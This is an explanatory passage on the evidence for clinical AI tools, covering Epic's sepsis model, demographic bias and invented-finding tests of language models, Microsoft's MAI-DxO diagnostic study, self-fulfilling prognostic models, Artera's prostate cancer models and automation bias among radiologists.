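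Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that were already using it. It did better than the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the new version's inputs, so its predictions can still reflect what staff are doing. But it depends on this much less than the old version did. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate.

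The table shows how the new version performed at each site with the threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

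The thresholds differ so much that, as in breast screening, each hospital has to set its own.

The last column reflects missing data. The model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so the team excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. Getting a usable score in time therefore depends partly on how quickly the hospital can draw and test blood.

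The positive predictive values are also higher than the share of alerts a nurse would find to be correct. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the analysis counts a patient as correctly flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold. Only about one in 21 to one in 35 of the individual scores above the threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis began. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make them more accurate.

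Even in this test, the label depended partly on doctors' suspicion. A patient counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ damage and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counted as not having it. An alert could also prompt the orders that later made it look correct, although the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions.

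The study's fairness check has the same weakness. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and Wong and colleagues found no other major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But as with the chest X-ray labels, the check cannot detect illness that doctors overlooked.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. The study did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

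### Changing only who the patient is

A large language model learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, so it can read a doctor's notes directly. It can also absorb stereotypes from its training text. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the description of the patient.

In 2025 Omar and colleagues published what was then the largest such study. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarises the results. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment if the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income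 patients. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the case called for.

The effects on other decisions were much smaller. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 invented cases and 23 patient descriptions. All nine models changed their mental health advice for some groups. GPT-4o, for example, was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. But only two models changed their judgement of urgency significantly. Across all the models, the affected groups were less than two percentage points more likely to be classed as urgent. With 432,000 answers, even a difference that small can be statistically significant.

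Homelessness can affect both a patient's health and where it is safe to send them, so a different answer for a homeless patient may be right. But UCSF reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

Tests like these can also underestimate bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that few aspects of discrimination are as easy to test as the effect of changing a name. In real notes, a patient's background can also show in their address, job, gaps in their history and the words a doctor uses to describe them.

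Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 physician-checked cases and found that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found that models designed to reason step by step were fairer in medical decisions, but that larger or more capable models were not necessarily fairer. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, and these results do not show how those models behave.

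The biases also differ between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, one of which, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional machine learning for sorting emergency patients by urgency. The language models handled missing data and changes in the mix of patients better, but they treated men and women differently, especially in certain racial groups. A hospital that switched to a language model to handle incomplete records could therefore introduce a new bias.

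Simple instructions reduce bias only partly. UCSF reports that prompting reduced it in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. Checking only the final recommendation can miss some of the remaining bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may give the same answer for two patients but add an assumption about one of them, such as that the patient will not take their medicine. If that assumption enters the record, it can influence the next doctor or model that reads it.

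### Missing images and invented findings

When a model reads notes and images together, a correct answer does not prove that it used the image, because the text may be enough. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* by removing the images from diagnostic questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5 answered about 81% correctly with the images and about 68% without them. The images helped, but GPT-5 could answer most of the questions without them, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

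There is still little evidence on how fair these models are. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model on detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from eye images and clinical notes. The model's overall accuracy was 65%, but accuracy differed by 5 percentage points between men and women, 11 between racial groups and 13 between ethnic groups. Adding eight worked examples from a balanced mix of patients to the prompt cut the average gap from 9.9 to 5.8 points and raised accuracy slightly. However, a model that is wrong in about a third of cases is not fit to diagnose anyone, and larger models may have different gaps.

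Language models can also treat invented findings as real. In their GPT-5 study, Omar and colleagues inserted one made-up detail, such as a test that does not exist, into each case. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Adding an instruction to be careful cut GPT-5's rate to about 8%. Patient records contain mistakes, and staff often copy old entries into new notes. A model that builds on a false entry can make it look better supported than it was.

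### Very hard cases, in simulation

Models with these faults can still be very good at diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

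On 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The estimated cost of its tests was also a third to a half of the physicians' cost.

The physicians were generalists working alone. Hospitals usually give cases like the NEJM ones to specialists or teams, which the study did not include. Much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and it did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5's advice changed with the patient's background in the test by Omar and colleagues. High diagnostic accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a model gives similar patients the same advice.

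Simulated cases are good for comparing diagnosticians because everyone starts with the same patient and the correct answer is known. The 47-point lead over physicians with references is too large to be due to chance, and is strong evidence that such a system can now reason from findings to a diagnosis better than a generalist working alone.

We can learn little about false alarms from these results. Every NEJM case involves a patient with something unusual to find, whereas most people who see a doctor about tiredness or a headache do not have a rare disease. A system that suspected rare diseases too readily could do very well on these cases and still send many healthy people for unnecessary tests. The NEJM also publishes its cases, so some of them may have been in a model's training data.

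The information in published cases is also cleaner than in a clinic, because doctors have already picked out and checked the facts that matter. In a clinic, a patient may forget a symptom, and the record may be missing a test or contain a false entry of the kind GPT-5 often accepted.

The emergency cases are closer to everyday practice because they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of real records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. But those records contain results only for the tests that staff ordered. If the AI orders a different test, the simulation has to withhold the result or generate a fictional one. The answer counted as correct also depends on what the hospital's doctors concluded.

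The tests of demographic bias are similarly limited. They change only the patient's demographic label, so they show that the label affects a model's answer. They do not measure how often a doctor would follow that answer or how many patients it would harm.

Studies with real patients can fill some of these gaps. Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026) describes a comparison of emergency room diagnoses by physicians and o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. The model did better, but the comparison covered only 76 real cases and tested second opinions, not treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients either. Establishing that requires a trial in working clinics, such as the one researchers ran in Nairobi. Microsoft has announced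 a study of real patients in the emergency department and wards of Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied its emergency cases.

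## When is an accurate prediction a poor guide to treatment?

A tool can correctly predict that a patient will do badly without showing whether treatment would help. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to compare the patient's likely outcomes with and without it. Most prognostic models estimate only the outcome expected under the care doctors gave in the past.

### Prognosis and benefit as formulas

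Let x stand for what a tool knows about a patient. Let S₁(x) be the chance that such a patient survives with a treatment, and S₀(x) the chance without it. The benefit of the treatment is the difference:

B(x) = S₁(x) − S₀(x)

A treatment-benefit model estimates B(x). A prognostic model estimates how often patients like this one survived in the past. If doctors treated a share t(x) of them, and chose whom to treat without regard to anything else that affects survival, the prognosis is:

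R(x) = t(x) × S₁(x) + [1 − t(x)] × S₀(x)

R(x) alone does not determine the two survival chances. If doctors treated everyone, then t(x) = 1 and R(x) = S₁(x), so the data contain no information about S₀(x), the chance of survival without treatment. A patient with a predicted survival of 50% might then have a 25% chance without treatment, or the same 50% chance.

van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, point out that a prognosis assumes doctors will keep making the decisions they have always made, while the reason for giving them the model is to change those decisions. A larger dataset or a more flexible algorithm estimates R(x) more precisely but leaves this problem untouched.

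Prognosis is a good guide to treatment if the treatment lowers everyone's risk by about the same proportion. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1, so treating the highest-risk patients first prevents the most heart attacks. This reasoning requires an estimate of each patient's risk without the drug, and trial evidence that the proportion is similar in different patients. It fails if the feature that worsens the outlook also changes how well the treatment works.

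### A harmful rule with a rising AUC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe such a case. A hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast tumours die sooner, so the model predicts correctly. But fast tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

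In an invented example of this effect, half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and the hospital has so far treated everyone. With treatment, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months. Without treatment, those figures would be 65% and 25%.

| Patients treated | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Average survival | AUC of the model |
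|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 0.73 |
| Fast tumours only | 65% | 50% | 57.5% | 0.58 |

Under the hospital's new rule (second row), 125 more of every 1,000 patients die within six months. The AUC rises because the model gives slow tumours the higher score, and the survival rates for slow and fast tumours have moved further apart. Before the rule, 58% of survivors and 38% of those who died had slow tumours. Under the rule, the figures are 74% and 29%, so tumour speed separates survivors from those who died much better. A team that monitored only the AUC would report that the model had improved.

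The opposite rule, in the third row, has the lowest AUC in the table, but it spares just as many patients radiotherapy and leads to 25 deaths per 1,000 instead of 125.

### What the theorem covers

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment rule than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. Both restricted rules in the table count as harmful because the definition covers only the outcome that the model predicts. The mathematics does not determine whether sparing 500 patients radiotherapy is worth 25 earlier deaths.

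The main result is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling, even in a very simple setting where the model uses one feature with two values, such as slow and fast, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model is introduced, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.

In this setting, suppose that the model predicts survival and that the treatment lowers no group's chance of surviving. If the hospital gives the treatment only to the group with the better forecast, the model's AUC cannot fall, as long as neither group is certain to live or die. But this rule harms patients if everyone was treated before and the treatment helped the group that loses it. The proof does not depend on the model's original AUC, so a good score in external validation does not protect against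 this harm.

Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so anyone who knows the old policy can work out what a change in AUC means:

| Group treated under the new rule | Patients treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
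| High predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row shows the effect of a preventive drug. If a hospital gives the drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack and it works, they have fewer heart attacks. They become harder to tell from low-risk patients, so the tool's AUC falls. A hospital that mistook this for failure might stop using a tool that was saving lives.

The table can be used to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper test, but van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend it for evaluating new models. It also assumes that nothing else has changed, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can also change the AUC. The proof does not cover hospitals that have treated some patients of each kind in the past, as most have.

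The paper contains no patient data. Its simulations produced harmful, self-fulfilling models with treatment effects of ordinary size, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. They show that the problem can occur without extreme conditions, but not how often it does. It could also arise in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use a prognostic score, the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether this harms those patients depends on how well they would have responded to more treatment, which the score does not measure.

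### When calibration hides the harm

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the tumour example, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast tumours and only 25% of those patients now survive. But a tool can also become miscalibrated because it helps patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of septic shock. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and fewer patients go into shock, so the model appears to overestimate the risk.

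Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan might deserve a second look because successful treatment could explain them. They offer no evidence that it does. The model's predictions also seem to have reflected doctors' earlier suspicions, which is at least as likely a cause.

The companion theorem concerns a model that was well calibrated on past patients and that doctors then use to decide whom to treat. The model stays calibrated only if, in every group, either the treatment stays the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

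That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model can be very useful without changing survival or calibration. If it identifies a group whose survival a treatment does not affect, doctors could withdraw the treatment and spare those patients its side effects.

Retraining, the usual response to lost calibration, can make matters worse. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. They die without the machine, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients. If the tumour hospital retrained its model, the prediction for fast tumours would drop from 50% to 25%. The model would then be perfectly calibrated with an AUC of 0.73, but neither measure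 would show that patients were dying for lack of radiotherapy.

### Testing the treatment rule

One remedy is to build a model that makes two predictions for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. Randomised trials are the best source of data for this. They assign treatment by chance, so treated and untreated patients with the same features are alike on average, and their outcomes directly provide estimates for both predictions. But most single trials are too small to provide these estimates for many features at once.

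Hospital records cover far more patients, but doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome. In early lung cancer, for example, older patients are less likely to have surgery and also likely to die sooner, so surgery looks better than it is, a bias called confounding. Researchers can correct for it by comparing patients of the same age, but only if the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice and the outcome. A surgeon may have noticed that a patient was frail without writing it down. In their 2024 article, van Amsterdam and colleagues advise drawing a diagram of the assumed causes and then calculating how far an unrecorded factor could shift the result.

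A second remedy is to test the treatment rule instead of the prediction, which can be done with data from a finished trial. Suppose a radiotherapy trial had randomly assigned 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours to treatment, and the same numbers to no treatment. To test the rule "treat only slow tumours", a researcher selects the patients whose assignment matched it: the 100 treated patients with slow tumours, of whom 70 survived, and the 100 untreated patients with fast tumours, of whom 25 survived. Survival under the rule is 95 out of 200, or 47.5%, compared with 60% if everyone is treated. This test would therefore have shown that the rule was harmful before any hospital adopted it.

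This calculation assumes that doctors always follow the rule. To account for what they actually do, researchers can run a cluster-randomised trial, in which they randomly give some groups of clinicians access to the tool and compare all their patients with those of the other clinicians. This is the strongest test of whether a tool helps, and even an ordinary prognostic model could pass it. But such trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that changes in patients and practice during that time may make the model obsolete. The trials also don't test the two predictions for each patient, because doctors in both arms still choose the treatment.

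Following new patients to see whether the predictions come true cannot replace either test, although cancer researchers often regard it as the gold standard. The tumour model would pass this check before the hospital changed its rule, and would pass again afterwards if the check used the AUC.

### A model for hormone therapy in prostate cancer

Artera, a US company, has a model that aims to estimate directly how much a patient would benefit from treatment. Many men whose cancer has not spread beyond the prostate have radiotherapy, and adding drugs that suppress male hormones lowers their average risk of distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body). But most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop metastases, and the drugs can cause hot flushes, sexual problems and loss of muscle and bone. Guidelines recommend the drugs based on a man's prognosis, although grouping men by prognosis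 has not shown which of them the drugs help most.

*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used biopsy slides and clinical data from 5,727 men in five randomised trials. Software first learned to describe prostate tissue from 2.5 million small patches of slide, without data on the men's outcomes. A second model combined these descriptions with clinical data from 2,024 men in two of the trials, and learned to score how much each man's risk of metastasis differed with and without hormone therapy. The team set the threshold so that about a third of men were "model-positive", meaning likely to benefit from the therapy.

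In one of the two trials used for training, every man had hormone therapy, and in the other none did. Because these men were not randomly assigned to the therapy, any other difference between the trials could look like an effect of the drugs, much as differences between hospitals were mistaken for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays.

The validation avoided this weakness because it used 1,594 men from a fifth trial, which had randomly assigned them to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with four months of hormone therapy. The two statisticians who ran the validation both worked for Artera, although the paper calls them independent. However, the developers had fixed the model beforehand. The table gives the share of men with distant metastases after 15 years.

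| Group | Men | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-positive | 543 (34%) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Model-negative | 1,051 (66%) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |

The hazard ratio is the rate of metastasis with hormone therapy divided by the rate without it, so 0.34 means about a third of the rate. The benefit was statistically significant only in model-positive men. On its own, this is weak evidence that the therapy works better for them, because a treatment can work equally well in two groups and reach significance in only one by chance. The right check is an interaction test, which tests whether the two hazard ratios differ by more than chance would explain. Its p-value was 0.01, so a difference this large would be unusual if hormone therapy worked equally well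 in both groups.

Prognosis alone does not explain the result either. Model-positive men started at higher risk, so they would have gained more even if the drugs had cut everyone's rate of metastasis by the same 36%. But they would then have gained about 5 percentage points and the other men between 2 and 3. Model-positive men actually gained 10.5 points and the others 0.5.

The same trial shows how a prognosis depends on past care. Metastases were about twice as common in the model-positive group as in the model-negative group among men who had radiotherapy alone, but no more common among men who also had hormone therapy. Records from a hospital that gave everyone hormone therapy would therefore not have shown a higher risk for model-positive men. A doctor who relied on a prognostic model built from those records might have withheld the drugs from the men who needed them most.

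The evidence supports the claim that the model separates men by how much hormone therapy lowers their risk of metastasis, but it comes from one trial, and a second would make the claim much firmer. Spratt and colleagues go further in their published abstract, writing that the drugs "did not provide benefit" in model-negative men. The figures are compatible with the drugs causing anything from 3.7 percentage points fewer metastases in that group to 2.8 points more. If these men skip the drugs, the best estimate is 5 extra metastases per 1,000 men over 15 years, but 37 would not be surprising. Men would differ on whether to accept that risk to avoid the side effects.

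The model also did not identify men who live longer because of hormone therapy. The interaction tests gave p-values of 0.23 for overall survival and 0.31 for survival without metastasis. These tests had little chance of finding a difference, since 78% of the deaths in the trial were from causes other than prostate cancer. Deaths from prostate cancer followed the same pattern as metastases, falling with hormone therapy from 12.7% to 2.6% in model-positive men and from 6.5% to 5.3% in the rest.

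*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports interim results from ASTuTE, a trial of how the test influences doctors' decisions about hormone therapy. A changed decision helps a patient only if the estimate of how much the therapy would benefit them is right.

### A prognostic score in the same role

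Artera also has a prognostic model for prostate cancer. In *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model to Guide Use of Whole-Pelvic Radiation Therapy*, Sayan, Huang and colleagues (2026) explored whether it could guide a different choice, between irradiating the whole pelvis and irradiating only the prostate. They studied 81 men from a randomised trial whose data was not used to build the model. Whole-pelvic treatment lowered the five-year rate of biochemical failure (recurrence detected by blood tests) from 79% to 41% in men the model rated high-risk, and from 33% to 18% in the other men.

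The treatment cut the rate by roughly half in both groups, which amounted to a gain of 38 percentage points for high-risk men and 15 for the others. The larger gain makes the score look like a good guide to treatment, but the interaction test gave a p-value of 0.30, and 0.82 for distant metastasis. Sayan and colleagues therefore present the pattern as a hypothesis and estimate that testing it would take about 500 men, even if the true difference between the groups is as large as the one they saw.

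### The device that estimates risk

The FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025. The software estimates a man's ten-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, but not how much he would benefit from hormone therapy or any other treatment. It bases its estimates only on images of biopsy slides. Laboratory staff can enter clinical data, but the software only copies the data into the report.

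This device is easy to confuse with the hormone therapy model. Artera also sells a laboratory test, under different rules, that combines slides with clinical data. A sample report from Artera shows a prognostic risk group on the same page as a positive or negative result for hormone therapy. Imaging Technology News' *Multimodal AI Shows No Evidence of Bias in Prostate Cancer Study* (2025) covers a study of only the prognostic model, but also says that oncologists can learn from Artera's results whether a patient is likely to benefit from a particular therapy.

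The FDA's decision summary says the device's risk estimates may help reduce both undertreatment and overtreatment. The study behind the authorisation did not test whether they do. It looked back at 886 men from three US sites, of whom 41% had surgery, 36% had active surveillance (regular checks instead of immediate treatment) and 23% had radiotherapy. The ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the device's "high" category and 3.3% in the "low" one, so the device separates men by risk well. But these are risks under the care the men received, so a man in the low category cannot take 3.3% as his risk if he declines treatment.

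The summary also breaks the results down by treatment. According to Innolitics' copy of its tables, 33.4% of high-category men developed metastases after radiotherapy and 22.6% after surgery. These figures are not evidence that surgery works better. The treatments were not assigned at random, so the men who had radiotherapy may have been sicker to begin with. With 64 and 53 men in the two groups, the difference could also be due to chance.

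### Does the risk score mean the same for Black men?

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model* (Roach, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prognostic models "performed well across racial subgroups without evidence of algorithmic bias". The study covered 5,708 men from five randomised trials, 948 of them African American. Higher scores were associated with more metastases in both African American men (hazard ratio 1.2, 95% interval 1.0 to 1.3) and other men (hazard ratio 1.4, 95% interval 1.3 to 1.5).

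Those two ratios suggest that the score separates African American men by risk somewhat less sharply. Judging by the rounded figures, the difference is borderline statistically significant, so "without evidence" of bias is a generous reading. The test was also easy, because Roach, Zhang and colleagues had developed the models on these same five trials, as they report in *Prostate cancer risk in African American men*, a 2022 conference abstract.

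The study behind the FDA's decision used patients from outside those trials. Its results by race are less reassuring, and only 72 of its 886 men were African American.

| Device category | African American men | Ten-year risk of metastasis (95% interval) | Other men | Ten-year risk of metastasis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 9.0% (1.3–26.3%) | 492 | 2.9% (1.5–5.2%) |
| Intermediate | 26 | 8.7% (1.4–24.8%) | 188 | 6.3% (3.2–10.8%) |
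| High | 10 | 35.6% (1.6–77.2%) | 134 | 27.4% (18.6–36.9%) |

If the 9.0% estimate is right, an African American man with a "low" result has three times the risk of other men with that result, and it might persuade him to put off treatment he needs. But the estimate is based on two metastases among 36 men. It is higher than 2 out of 36 because many men had less than ten years of follow-up, so a late metastasis is counted against only the few men still being followed. One metastasis more or fewer would change the estimate by several percentage points.

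In the low category, 11 of the 492 other men developed metastases. If African American men had the same risk, a group of 36 would include two or more men with metastases about one time in five. So the study cannot establish that the device underestimates risk in African American men, or that it is safe for them, since their true risk could be above 20%. The FDA's summary describes the risk categories as validated in both groups, but advises doctors to bear in mind the small number of African American men. To detect a difference of this size reliably, a study would probably need between 100 and 200 African American men in the low category alone, all followed for ten years.

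The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Roach and colleagues tested whether men with higher scores did worse than men of the same race with lower scores. The FDA's table compares the actual risk of patients given the same label, which is a test of calibration, and a model can rank patients well without being well calibrated. The software also differed, since Roach and colleagues tested models that use clinical data along with the slides.

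The men in the two studies may also have received different care. Mack Roach, interviewed in *AI Predicts Prostate Cancer Prognosis Fairly Across Races* (Sava, 2025), stresses that trial rules controlled the quality of treatment so that race could not affect it. The men in the FDA study had ordinary care, and Imaging Technology News notes that Black men often receive less aggressive treatment for prostate cancer. By the formula for R(x), two men with identical tumours have different prognoses if their doctors treat them differently. A model trained on men with equal care would then underestimate the risk for men who get less care. Neither study tested this explanation.

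There is even less evidence on who benefits from hormone therapy within each racial group. About a fifth of the men in the validation trial, 306 in all, were African American, and Spratt and colleagues say this was too few to assess the model in them. If a third of these men were model-positive and responded like the other model-positive men, there would have been only about seven metastases among those given radiotherapy alone and two among those also given the drugs. Roach says in the interview that the fairness study does not address treatment choices either, although he expects the model to work similarly across races for those choices too.

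In the newest study, from Ghana, *An artificial intelligence–digital pathology algorithm to predict outcomes* (Webking, Trivedi and colleagues, March 2026) applied Artera's prognostic model to 88 African men, nearly all of whom had radiotherapy. The model's concordance index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that take time to appear, was 0.84 for recurrence and 0.86 for distant metastasis. This is encouraging because the men came from a health system unlike those that supplied the training data. But typical follow-up was only 27 months, and the estimates are imprecise. Men whose score was one standard deviation higher had 2.7 times the rate of metastasis, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 6.3.

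The index measures how well the model ranks men by risk, so the result does not show whether a "low" score means the same ten-year risk in Ghana as in the United States. Webking and colleagues did not compare men who had hormone therapy with men who did not, and a model that ranks these men well by risk could still be a poor guide to which of them should have the therapy.

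## Do doctors catch the tool's mistakes?

Developers and hospitals often respond to worries about errors by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. The instructions for commercial radiology tools typically make the health professional responsible for every decision that follows, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Leaving the final decision to doctors protects patients only if they notice when the tool is wrong. Doctors made the final choice when using the tool that treated cost as a stand-in for illness, but they corrected little of its bias.

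### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. A doctor might order a biopsy of a harmless spot because the software marked it, or overlook a tumour because the software marked nothing. The standard terms for these, used in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026), are errors of commission and errors of omission. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, as rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm.

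One tool can encourage both. In the 1,000-patient example, the tool flags 180 people and half of them are healthy, so a doctor soon gets used to false alarms and may start to dismiss real ones. The tool also clears 820 people, of whom 10 are ill. A doctor who re-reads every cleared scan will find one missed case per 82 scans, or one per 892 if the disease is ten times rarer. Checking carefully is hard to keep up when it almost never changes the result.

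People also miss things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. Software that marks every abnormality could help, but a mark in one place could also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

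### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

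In a smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans rated clear: without AI → with AI |
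|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60% → 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63% → 63% |

The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. They are based on a comparison with right suggestions, so part of each fall is the loss of the help a right suggestion gives. The brain-scan study compared the same readers with and without AI, which isolates the effect of a false alarm, and false alarms did not sway its very experienced readers. But each group had only 30 readings, and the false-alarm result doesn't show how readers do when the AI misses an aneurysm.

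The mammogram result may also not fully apply to practice, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Frequent errors give readers more chance to become suspicious, so readers might be misled by a larger share of the errors if only 2% of suggestions were wrong.

A doctor can also read an image correctly and still follow the tool's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents chose a BI-RADS category and what to do next for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the residents' categories did not get significantly worse, but their treatment plans did. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the plan to follow the AI.

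### Biased models, with and without explanations

Regulators have encouraged developers to show how a model reached its result, so that a doctor can spot faulty reasoning. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps, in a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed case descriptions, chest X-rays and test results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

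Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so participants who saw them had a visible clue to the bias.

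| AI shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
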